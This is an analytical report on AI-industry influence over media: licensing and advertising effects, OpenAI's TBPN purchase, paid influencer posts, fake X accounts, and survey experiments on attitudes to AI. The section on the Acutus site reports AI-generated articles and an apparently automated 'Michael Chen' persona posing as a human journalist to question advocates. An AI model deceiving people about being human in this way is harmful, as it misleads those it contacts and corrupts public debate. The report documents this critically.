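The closest evidence concerns advertising. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues studied how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The effect was larger for severe recalls, which do the most damage to a manufacturer's reputation, and smaller where newspapers competed for readers.

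Governments that advertise seem to get similar treatment. In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (2011), Di Tella and Franceschelli studied the four main Argentine newspapers from 1998 to 2007. When a newspaper's monthly government advertising was one standard deviation higher, its front pages carried about a quarter of a page less coverage of government corruption that month. They caution that this is a correlation, but they compared each newspaper with itself over time, so the explanation can't simply be that governments advertise in newspapers that already agree with them.

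These results make it plausible that payments from AI companies affect coverage, but advertising probably gives a company more leverage than a licensing deal does. A car maker can cancel next month's advertisements after a bad story, while OpenAI's agreement with News Corp runs for five years.

### Comparing outlets with and without deals

To test whether deals with AI companies affect coverage, a researcher could compare the share of favourable AI stories at outlets with and without deals, before and after the deals began.

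| Outlets | Favourable before | Favourable after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With deals | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Without deals | 38% | 43% | +5 points |

Favourable coverage rose by six points at the outlets with deals. It also rose by five points at outlets that received nothing, perhaps because the products had improved. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the deals explain only one point (6 − 5), and looking only at the outlets with deals would overstate their effect. Comparing the groups only after the deals would also overstate it, because two of the three points between them (46 − 43) were there from the start.

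*Negative Shocks and Advertising Strategy* used a method economists call difference-in-differences to show that Chinese newspapers gave less coverage to companies caught in misconduct if those companies spent more on advertising.

A one-point effect would be hard to detect. If each of the four percentages came from 1,000 stories, sampling error alone would give the estimate a 95% margin of error of plus or minus six points. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 37,000 stories for each percentage.

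Even with enough stories, the two groups' coverage might have followed different trends without the deals, because OpenAI doesn't choose publishers at random. An expert quoted by the Reuters Institute said it appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Large publishers may have been changing their technology coverage anyway, so a researcher should check whether the two groups' coverage followed similar trends in the years before the deals.

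OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that ChatGPT cited pages from publishers with OpenAI deals 48% more often than pages from other publishers, and they present this gap as a reward for signing. But the gap was 46% across all seven AI search tools in the study. Although that figure includes ChatGPT, it suggests that much of the gap exists because OpenAI signed well-known publishers, which any search tool would cite often.

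The comparison group can also distort the results. If it includes the New York Times, and the Times has become harsher because of its lawsuit, the deals will seem to have softened coverage more than they did. If it includes publishers that have softened their coverage in the hope of getting a deal, the comparison will hide a real effect. Some outlets may also be in the wrong group. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* describes publishers that stopped blocking OpenAI's software without announcing a deal, which could mean they had a private one.

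Comparing coverage before and after a deal's announcement can also mislead, because negotiations may start much earlier. VandeHei began talking to AI companies in late 2023, more than a year before Axios announced its agreement. If an outlet's coverage softens during negotiations, the comparison will underestimate the deal's effect.

Counting favourable stories also misses the unfavourable ones that an outlet never ran. The recall study avoided this problem by starting from the recalls and measuring how much each newspaper published about them. A researcher could do the same with events that embarrassed an AI developer, such as the breach at Hugging Face.

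Publishers that are paid by one AI company while suing another would be especially useful for such a study. The Times licenses its articles to Amazon while suing OpenAI, and News Corp is paid by OpenAI and Meta while suing Perplexity. Comparing a newsroom's coverage of a company that pays it with its coverage of a company it is suing would rule out differences in editors, politics and readers as explanations, although the companies may deserve different coverage.

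## Media and messages that the industry owns or pays for

OpenAI, which was already paying publishers, bought a talk show in April 2026. That spring, journalists and campaigners also linked paid social media posts and a fake news site to political groups with AI industry funding, though the evidence for the news site is weaker. A company that owns or pays for a message doesn't need a journalist to adopt it, so industry influence is easier to prove in these cases, but it still depends on the audience believing the message.

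### OpenAI's talk show

The Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN) is a live online show, popular in Silicon Valley, that entrepreneurs John Coogan and Jordi Hays host for three hours every weekday. OpenAI announced on 2 April 2026 that it had bought the show. The price was hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions* (Shontell, 2026).

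OpenAI published its reasons for buying TBPN. In *OpenAI acquires TBPN*, Simo (2026), who was in charge of OpenAI's applications, told staff that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us" and that the company had a responsibility to help create a space for constructive conversation about AI. Simo also promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and wrote that the agreement explicitly protected this. That is better written protection than Axios has, since Axios's contract with OpenAI doesn't mention independence. But Simo didn't quote the clause or explain what the hosts could do if OpenAI broke it.

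Other parts of the message are hard to reconcile with the promise. TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, a former political strategist who heads OpenAI's global affairs and its lobbying. Simo also wanted the TBPN team to help with OpenAI's communications and marketing outside the show. The people who decide how hard to press an OpenAI executive on air could therefore also be working on the company's image.

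Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's post about the show's hosts: "I don't expect them to go any easier on us". He may well have meant it, but hosts can become gentler without being told to once the company they cover employs them, and executives at rival companies may become less willing to appear.

OpenAI probably bought the show to improve its image, though this is an inference. Shontell wrote that the company had struggled with its image for over a year, and Palazzolo, in *Why OpenAI's Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast*, reported that Simo led the deal after a series of public relations stumbles. Hays described the sale as a move "from commentary to real impact" in how people understand the technology, which suggests the hosts don't see their new job as commentary alone.

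Nobody seems to have published a comparison of TBPN before and after the sale. The episodes are online, so a researcher could count how often the hosts challenge claims by OpenAI and by its rivals in each period. But finding no difference might only mean that the show was already friendly before the sale. Simo praised the hosts for having helped many brands market themselves online.

### Paid posts about China and American AI

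The influencer campaign is nearly as well documented as the purchase, but the people behind it dispute who was responsible. It was sponsored by Build American AI, a nonprofit that supporters of the industry launched in autumn 2025 to promote federal rather than state regulation of AI (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). The nonprofit is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums from people and companies for political spending independent of the candidates. Super PACs have to report their donors, but nonprofits like Build American AI don't.

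In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies were recruiting influencers for Build American AI. Lorenz learned of the campaign through an invitation from one of the agencies, SM4, and several other influencers confirmed that they had received similar ones. The agencies offered fees such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. Sample lines for the influencers included "China is trying really hard to beat the US in AI" and "I'm Team USA!!!" The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reproduces long passages from the article.

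Lorenz identified two influencers who had posted for the campaign. Megan Linke, who makes videos about family life and children's sport, described how AI kept her organised and said it was important to keep building it in the United States. Uche Madson told 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI would help create jobs. Both labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name Build American AI, so their followers could tell that someone had paid, but not that the sponsor was a political group. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, calls the ads "undisclosed", which is true of these two influencers' posts only in that they did not name the sponsor. The $5,000 figure comes from the agencies' offers, so it is unclear what either woman earned.

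A briefing document shows that Build American AI started its campaign with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, and planned to add left-leaning political commentators, business figures and men who post about lifestyle. Pew found that distrust of AI companies grew among Democrats between 2024 and 2026, so left-leaning audiences were a sensible target. A mother who uses AI to plan her week may also persuade them more than an industry spokesperson would, as long as they don't know who wrote her talking points.

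The agency told Lorenz that it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Vlasto leads the super PAC with Zac Moffatt. If the agency was right, the super PAC's leadership was responsible for the campaign.

### Who pays, and what OpenAI denies

The super PAC Leading the Future has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. That total comes from official filings that Koltai (2026) examined for the investigative outlet Bellingcat in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Transformer reported that by June the Brockmans had given $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each. Critics often call the group "OpenAI's super PAC", although most of the money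 came from donors outside OpenAI.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company had "no corporate affiliation" with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support, according to the newsletter Obsolete. OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it doesn't direct Leading the Future.

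The best evidence against this denial comes from Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, who texted Transformer on 3 May that four separate entities funded the project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said the Brockmans hadn't donated to Build American AI either.

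Leamer may have carelessly written "OpenAI" when he meant its president. The super PAC's filings are public and name the Brockmans. Build American AI's donors are secret, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI paid the nonprofit directly. Some of the Brockmans' money could also have reached the nonprofit through Leading the Future, which had passed it $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*.

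OpenAI and Leading the Future may also be connected in ways other than money. Lehane, the executive who oversees TBPN, advised on setting up Leading the Future, though OpenAI says he is no longer involved. The two organisations' positions have also shifted in the same direction. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill, SB 315, and Build American AI endorsed it shortly afterwards. Leading the Future then backed New York's RAISE Act, after spending millions to oppose the politician who sponsored it. This could reflect OpenAI's influence, but the group may also have noticed that voters wanted regulation.

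The distinction between personal and company donations may matter less to politicians than to lawyers. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist whom Obsolete quotes, wrote that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what "OpenAI wants". The New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer argued that personal donations let a company disown them or take credit for them as needed. These are observations about how influence works in Washington, and don't show that OpenAI ordered an influencer campaign.

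### Fake accounts, bought supporters and data centres

In June, Build American AI acknowledged that an outside vendor it had hired was behind several anonymous accounts on X, which Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, had exposed. Lorenz and Johnston had linked the nonprofit to two accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them and responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle.

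An account like "John Doomer" can help the industry by making its critics look violent. It also complicates studies of public opinion that rely on social media posts, because a researcher would count its posts as evidence of hostility to AI.

The group's "grassroots" movement was less deceptive. Build American AI claimed more than 500,000 supporters, and Transformer found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to collect sign-ups, or a little over a dollar per name if all of them came from the ads. The ads urged people to help the country "beat China" and had 10 to 12 million views by early March, or at least 20 for every supporter. Most of the supporters seem to be real people, but someone who typed an email address into a form may not have strong views on AI regulation. Leading the Future's leaders later put the number of supporters at close to a million.

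Before the November midterm elections, the group turned to data centres, which many communities were resisting. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reported that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Its message was that the United States should build the infrastructure to lead in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. It also launched its own super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who agreed.

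This campaign was public from the start, and its budget covered "earned media", meaning news coverage that an organisation gets without paying the outlet. Build American AI was therefore planning to give journalists material as well as reach the public directly. A report on local support for a data centre might quote people the group had recruited, and readers would have trouble telling them from neighbours who had turned up on their own.

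### A news site without reporters

The Wire by Acutus, a site that looked like a small news agency, appeared online on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months without naming any editors or reporters. In April 2026, someone from the site using the name "Michael Chen" emailed loaded questions about a Tennessee AI bill to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who published the findings on 24 April in Model Republic, the Midas Project's magazine.

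In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston makes a strong case that software wrote most of the site. An AI detector classified 69% of the articles as fully machine-written and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's publicly visible code was better evidence. It contained a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site also exposed its editing records, which showed that a typical review took 44 seconds from first correction to last. The automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the site published them anyway.

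"Chen" was probably software too. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an email sent to the campaign group under the same name in February, for an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". At least one person, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, answered such a request in good faith. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a group of independent journalists.

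It is much harder to establish who paid for the site. Johnston's argument relies on connections through two consulting firms, Novus Public Affairs and Targeted Victory. Fortune (2025) had already identified Moffatt, one of the super PAC's two leaders, as Targeted Victory's chief executive.

| Connection | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus and Novus | Novus' president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or shared two of the only four posts on X that linked to the site; articles favoured Novus clients | Proof that Novus owned or ran the site |
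| Novus and Targeted Victory | Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client | What Targeted Victory hired Novus to do |
| Targeted Victory and Leading the Future | Moffatt leads both | Whether either commissioned articles from Acutus |
| Leading the Future and OpenAI | OpenAI's president is a major donor | Any sign that OpenAI knew about the site |

The evidence connecting Acutus to Novus is circumstantial but quite persuasive. In January, for example, Acutus attacked the companies that manage prescription drug benefits, ten days before President Trump signed a reform that drug makers wanted. The drug makers' trade group, PhRMA, is a Novus client. The article's internal records listed "PhRMA statements" as a source, though it quoted nobody from PhRMA. Acutus also quoted Hynes himself praising New Hampshire's governor.

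The connection between the two consulting firms is the weakest part of the evidence. A client list shows that Targeted Victory bought something from Novus, but not that it bought articles about AI. Only about 14 of the site's 94 articles (roughly 15%) covered AI. Many of the others promoted drug makers, cryptocurrency firms or Republican candidates, and Targeted Victory has other clients that might have wanted help from Novus.

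According to Obsolete, the super PAC Leading the Future replied that it hadn't known about Acutus, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended its work with the vendor. The reply strengthened part of the case by confirming that a contractor for the super PAC used the site. It didn't name the contractor, and nothing published so far contradicts the claim that the super PAC's leaders didn't know. The word "used" also suggests that Acutus may have been a service for several paying customers, which would explain its odd mix of subjects.

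Johnston wrote "if I'm right" before concluding that the super PAC might be using Acutus, but others were less cautious. PauseAI, which Acutus had written about, said the site's ownership appeared to trace back to OpenAI, although the investigation hadn't established who owned it. Tech Oversight wrote that Leading the Future "was behind" it. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial, though the headline gives a different impression. Critics of the industry can also supply journalists with ready-made stories. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* mostly retold Johnston's account.

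The Midas Project campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, and Johnston believes that the same political network targeted Johnston personally through an anonymous account. These are reasons to check the conclusions carefully, especially those about OpenAI, but they don't weaken the evidence from the code, which Johnston didn't write.

Acutus had hardly any readers. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* called it a dismal failure and noted that it had published nothing new since Johnston's article. But a site like this can do harm without an audience. After the AI critic John Sherman made a remark about people burning down data centres, Acutus asked the clients of his video production firm whether they would keep working with him. The site also allowed AI companies' data-gathering software to read it and offered its articles free to other publishers, so some of its claims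 could have reached people through a chatbot or another outlet, though nobody has measured whether they did.

### Spending by the other side

AI developers also pay for messages that support regulation. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that calls for AI safety rules and opposes Leading the Future. Like Build American AI, Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, and in early 2026 Anthropic was its only known donor. Transformer pointed out that the group presents itself as fighting "Big Tech" while taking money from a company then worth $380 billion.

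Koltai analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that both networks fund separate super PACs for Democratic and Republican audiences. One group funded by Leading the Future praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior", while another praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA". Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, which Public First Action funds, also changed their tone on Trump to suit the voters.

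None of Koltai's example ads mentions AI. They may help elect politicians who will write AI laws, but they can hardly make viewers think better of AI developers. Build American AI's influencer posts, though much cheaper, are more relevant to public trust than most of the election spending.

Reporters have described fake accounts and a fake newsroom on Leading the Future's side, but nothing comparable from Public First Action. The difference may be real, but it may also reflect where people looked, since the Midas Project and Lorenz did much of the investigating and had already found one lead to follow.

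### Why exposed cases are a poor sample

These cases show that groups with AI industry money have used covert messaging, but they don't show how common it is. Investigators mostly found them because someone made a mistake. SM4 tried to recruit a journalist known for writing about influencers and politics, and Acutus left its editing tools publicly visible. More competent operators would be harder to catch, so the known cases may be clumsier than average.

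Existing counts don't show how much media about AI the industry pays for. The ratings company NewsGuard tracks more than 3,700 websites that publish machine-made news, up from 277 in June 2023, according to Plagiarism Today, but those sites cover all kinds of subjects and the count doesn't identify their sponsors. Google's public archive, which Koltai used, lists declared political ads on Google's own services, so it would miss a paid video on TikTok. A researcher could get a better estimate by confidentially asking a random sample of influencers whether anyone had offered them money to talk about AI.

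None of the three cases provides evidence on whether anyone was persuaded. Madson has 412,000 followers, but some may not have seen the post, and some who did must have scrolled past. Others may already have agreed that America should lead in AI. A randomised experiment would be needed to show whether such a video changes anyone's mind.

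## Experiments on how coverage changes attitudes

Survey experiments can test whether favourable coverage makes people trust AI developers more. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts about AI, then ask everyone the same questions. In most of these experiments, a single text changed attitudes slightly, and warnings often had more effect than praise. But the researchers mostly measured attitudes to the technology or to regulation, not trust in the companies.

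### How a survey experiment works

To test whether an enthusiastic article about Beacon 3 makes people think better of its invented maker, Northlight, researchers could randomly assign people to read it or not. Comparing people who chose to read it with people who didn't could be misleading, because someone who chooses to read about office software may already like AI. Random assignment removed the same problem in the trial that altered press releases.

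The articles should also differ in only one respect. If the enthusiastic article is about medicine and the critical one is about electricity bills, researchers can't tell whether readers reacted to the tone or the subject. This problem is hard to avoid because praise and criticism of AI usually concern different subjects.

Researchers measure attitudes on different scales, so they often convert their results into standard deviations. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and one of 0.8 is large. If an article had no effect, there would be a 50% chance that a randomly chosen person who read it had a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person who didn't. That chance rises to about 56% with an effect of 0.2 and about 71% with an effect of 0.8, assuming that the answers follow a bell curve.

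### Praise and warnings

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested two one-sentence messages on 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The "social progress" message said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" message said that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both messages and a fourth read neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a support score from 0 to 4.

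Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful message, 2.41 after the alarming one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and alarming messages was statistically significant, so neither message clearly changed support compared with reading no message. That difference was 0.17 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who read the hopeful message would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who read the alarming one about 55% of the time.

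The researchers also showed some people pictures, which made no clear difference by themselves. But support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful message came with images of Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) when the alarming one came with images of killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. An editor's choice of picture may strengthen a story's effect, though the highest and lowest of 16 combinations would differ somewhat by chance.

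In May 2024, an American experiment with about 3,000 people used mock news articles of just over 400 words, which resemble real coverage more closely than a single sentence does. One article promised better health care, safer streets and more personal teaching, while the other warned of harm in the same areas. A control group read only a definition of AI. The favourable article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points. The critical article lowered expectations by 0.80 points and support for development by 0.67. It also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, which the favourable article didn't clearly change.

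These differences may not come entirely from the articles. The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which couldn't happen in the control group because it had no article to read. The control group finished with 1,330 people, and the two groups that read articles finished with 829 and 877. Unless the researchers had planned a larger control group, they lost about a third of the people who were meant to read an article. Those who remained may have been more patient, or more interested in AI, than the control group.

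In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) also found that warnings had more effect than praise. They gave 2,142 American adults a short text on how AI could save energy in buildings, a text on how much electricity AI uses, or no text. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The favourable text raised the average rating by 20.5 points and the critical one lowered it by 29.4. The critical text also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, while the favourable one had no clear effect on those expectations.

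One explanation is negativity bias, the tendency of bad information to influence people more than good information. *The guarded engagement loop* describes this bias as well established. But it is hard to make praise and criticism equally strong. In the energy experiment, the favourable text was about heating and cooling buildings, while the critical text was about ChatGPT and compared AI's electricity use with that of whole countries. The critical text might have been more striking whatever its tone.

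If warnings do influence readers more, an AI developer gains less from a friendly story than it loses from an equally strong hostile one. Keeping a critical story out of the news would then help the company more than placing a favourable one. Experiments that compare published articles would not measure most of that benefit.

### Trust in the technology

Two groups of researchers asked people directly about their trust in AI, though not in its developers. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) had 1,491 American adults read three short news texts, on language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI and half about other scientific advances in the same fields. After each text, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided".

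People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. For dating, if one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the non-AI advance would be more trusting about 80% of the time.

The dating texts weren't very similar, however. The AI text was about romantic relationships with chatbots like Replika, while the other was about how the brain chemicals oxytocin and dopamine contribute to love. Someone may dislike chatbot girlfriends without distrusting AI in general, and a finding about the brain isn't a product people have to trust. The language texts differed in much the same way, since one was about GPT models and the other was about babies learning to talk. Only the medical texts covered similar things, a program that detects cervical cancer and a treatment for ovarian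 cancer, and the gap was smallest for that pair. That gap was also almost entirely among women, the people most likely to need either one.

The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether reading about AI raised or lowered people's trust. It shows only that they trust news of AI advances less than news of other advances.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read a news-style article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version emphasised progress and the other risk. Readers of the progress version trusted the AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale.

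But that figure applies only when the article described the chatbot plainly. The advantage of the progress frame disappeared when the article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic (0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03 points) or as precise and objective (0.43 − 0.48 = −0.05 points).

The descriptions mattered most in the articles about risk, where calling the chatbot precise and objective raised trust by 0.48 points, as much as the progress frame did with a plain description. Companies choose such adjectives carefully for their launch announcements, and a reporter who repeats them could raise readers' trust in a product even in an article about its dangers. The researchers didn't test real announcements, so this effect is only a possibility, but a study of tone alone would miss it.

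In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that focused on either progress or risk, then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. The article made no clear difference to their trust in the chatbot (0.11 points, plausible range −0.11 to 0.32). Perhaps people rely on their own experience once they have it, which would limit the influence of coverage now that so many use chatbots. But the article and the conversation were about different subjects, so an article about the chatbot might have had more effect.

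### Support for regulation and other policies

A company may care more about regulation than about whether people like it. Brodeur and colleagues asked whether AI companies should face stricter environmental rules, again on a scale from −100 to 100. The critical text raised support by 5.4 points, and the favourable one lowered it by 4.2, though the second change wasn't statistically significant. The first was significant only because the researchers had predicted its direction and used a more lenient one-sided test. The same texts changed beliefs about the environment much more, by 20 to 29 points. Readers seem to have accepted the texts' claims without changing their views on regulation much.

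People who read the favourable text said they were more likely to pay for a chatbot subscription, by 8 points, although the text was about buildings. They may think of "AI" as a single product, in which case good news about one use could benefit companies not involved in that use.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tested political messages in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0.

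The optimistic statement also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject, while the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign. A favourable message could therefore help companies avoid regulation even if it doesn't increase trust in them. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% did, so stated willingness is not a reliable guide to action.

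Campaigners who want more regulation also test messages. For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises such groups on how to talk about social problems, tested messages on 7,867 American adults, who had to look at each one for at least 30 seconds. The surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so some answers predate ChatGPT.

In surveys by the FrameWorks Institute, a message that AI "echoes" society's biases produced 1.75% more agreement that biased generative AI causes harm, compared with a control group. A version about AI echoing the interests of powerful people produced 6.5% more. Explaining how people choose the data, build the systems and interpret the results made readers less likely to think that AI doesn't need humans. The institute recommends both approaches, but its graphs show only results that support its recommendations.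 The last survey alone tested 14 messages on several outcomes, and with that many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance.

FrameWorks also tested a message saying that corporations control AI and put profits above the public interest, the most direct criticism of AI companies in any of these experiments. But the published graphs don't include its results, and the questions were about misconceptions, bias and policy, not about trust in the companies.

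### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The argument about criti-hype includes the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly American and some British. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read none.

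The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, showed no clear change. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, so one inconsistent result isn't surprising.

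This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But in the main questions, people could rate every danger as serious without choosing between them. Newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects there, even if readers stay just as concerned about those subjects.

The result also partly supports the criti-hype argument, because the warnings made AI seem more powerful. However, Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether that impression helps sales.

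In all groups, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. That fits the argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigners will mobilise more people by talking about everyday concerns such as jobs, relationships and mental health.

### What the experiments measured

The table sets out the main outcome of each experiment that bears on trust, risk or policy.

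| Experiment | People | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936 | Support for AI | 0.17 standard deviations higher after a hopeful message than an alarming one |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | 1,491 | Trust in an AI advance | 0.23 to 1.22 standard deviations lower than for other science |
| Silva Luna and colleagues, article | 862 | Trust in AI | 0.43 points out of 7 for progress over risk, with a plain description only |
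| Silva Luna and colleagues, chatbot | 868 | Trust in AI | No clear effect |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 | Support for regulating AI companies | 5.4 points higher after criticism, on a scale from −100 to 100 |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 | Demand for political intervention | 2.6 percentage points lower after optimism, 6.7 higher after pessimism |
| FrameWorks Institute | 7,867 | Understanding of bias and of the human role in AI | Up to about 7% compared with the control group |
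| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Concern about AI's risks | Higher for catastrophes, no consistent change for present harms |

None of these outcomes directly measures trust in AI developers. Battiston and colleagues asked about trust in "tech tycoons" at the end of their survey, but the answers aren't among their main results. The closest outcome is support for regulating AI companies, which is a poor measure of trust because someone can trust OpenAI and still want rules for the whole industry, or distrust it and think regulators would make things worse.

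Trust in AI isn't a good substitute either, since people can trust a chatbot and still distrust its maker.

### Who the message comes from

If the suspicion is right, readers should respond differently to a story when they know that a company supplied it. The most direct test would be to give everyone the same article but tell only some of them where it came from.

Brodeur and colleagues similarly showed all their readers the same claims, attributed to a scientific study or a scientist for half of them and to a news article for the other half. The attribution made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, how much people preferred a fridge with AI, and one such result could easily be chance. But scientists and journalists are both supposed to be independent, so the experiment provides little evidence about how readers would treat claims from a company with something to sell. Each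 text also had only about 430 readers. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect effects of 0.2 of a standard deviation, and could easily have missed one half that size.

Other researchers have tested labels that identify a text as AI-written. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people read an article about universal basic income with or without such a label. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy messages. Labelling the messages as AI-generated didn't stop people from believing them, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*.

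Press releases may lose more credibility when they are labelled as AI-written. University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* reports that readers found corporate news releases more credible when the researchers attributed them to a person rather than to AI. This was equally true of releases that gave information, apologised or expressed sympathy. Companies that use language models to write their releases therefore have a reason not to disclose it.

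These labels tell readers how someone produced a text, not who benefits from it. The best evidence on the effect of telling readers who benefits comes from research on other subjects. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read identical articles that they attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. One article, about nuclear-powered submarines, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trustworthy sources changed more minds at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. The students seem to have remembered the argument but stopped connecting it with its source. If readers treat AI news in the same way, telling them that a claim came from OpenAI would make them more careful for a while, but the claim could still influence them after that caution fades.

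Readers also have to notice the label. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested this in 2016 with an advertisement that looked like a news article. Only 17 of 242 people recognised it as advertising, although every version carried a label. Followers of the influencers whom Build American AI paid may have missed the advertising labels too.

A proper test for AI news could use one article about Beacon 3 in four versions. The first would attribute its claims to Northlight, the second would attribute them to a university, and the third would give no source. The fourth would carry a note saying it was based on Northlight's press release. Researchers would then ask readers, in separate questions, whether Northlight seemed competent, honest and well-meaning, and whether they had noticed the source. They would repeat the questions a month later to see whether the effect of the source had worn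 off.

This experiment wouldn't be especially expensive. About 400 people per version would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,600 to detect 0.1. But the result could be hard to interpret if the note made no difference, because readers might not care where stories come from, or might already assume that companies supply them.

### Why real effects may be smaller

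People in an experiment read things they would otherwise ignore. Battiston and colleagues didn't let anyone continue until they had correctly answered questions about the politician's statement, and more than four in ten made at least one mistake. Readers of a news site can stop after the headline. If an article changes the average reader's rating of a company by five points, but only one person in ten reads it, the average for the whole population changes by half a point. It could change less if most of those readers already agreed with the article.

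Researchers also usually ask their questions within minutes of participants reading the text. Someone who has just read that AI wastes electricity will naturally mention it when asked about AI and the environment, and may also guess what the researchers hope to find. This may be why Brodeur and colleagues found their largest effects on the question most closely related to the text.

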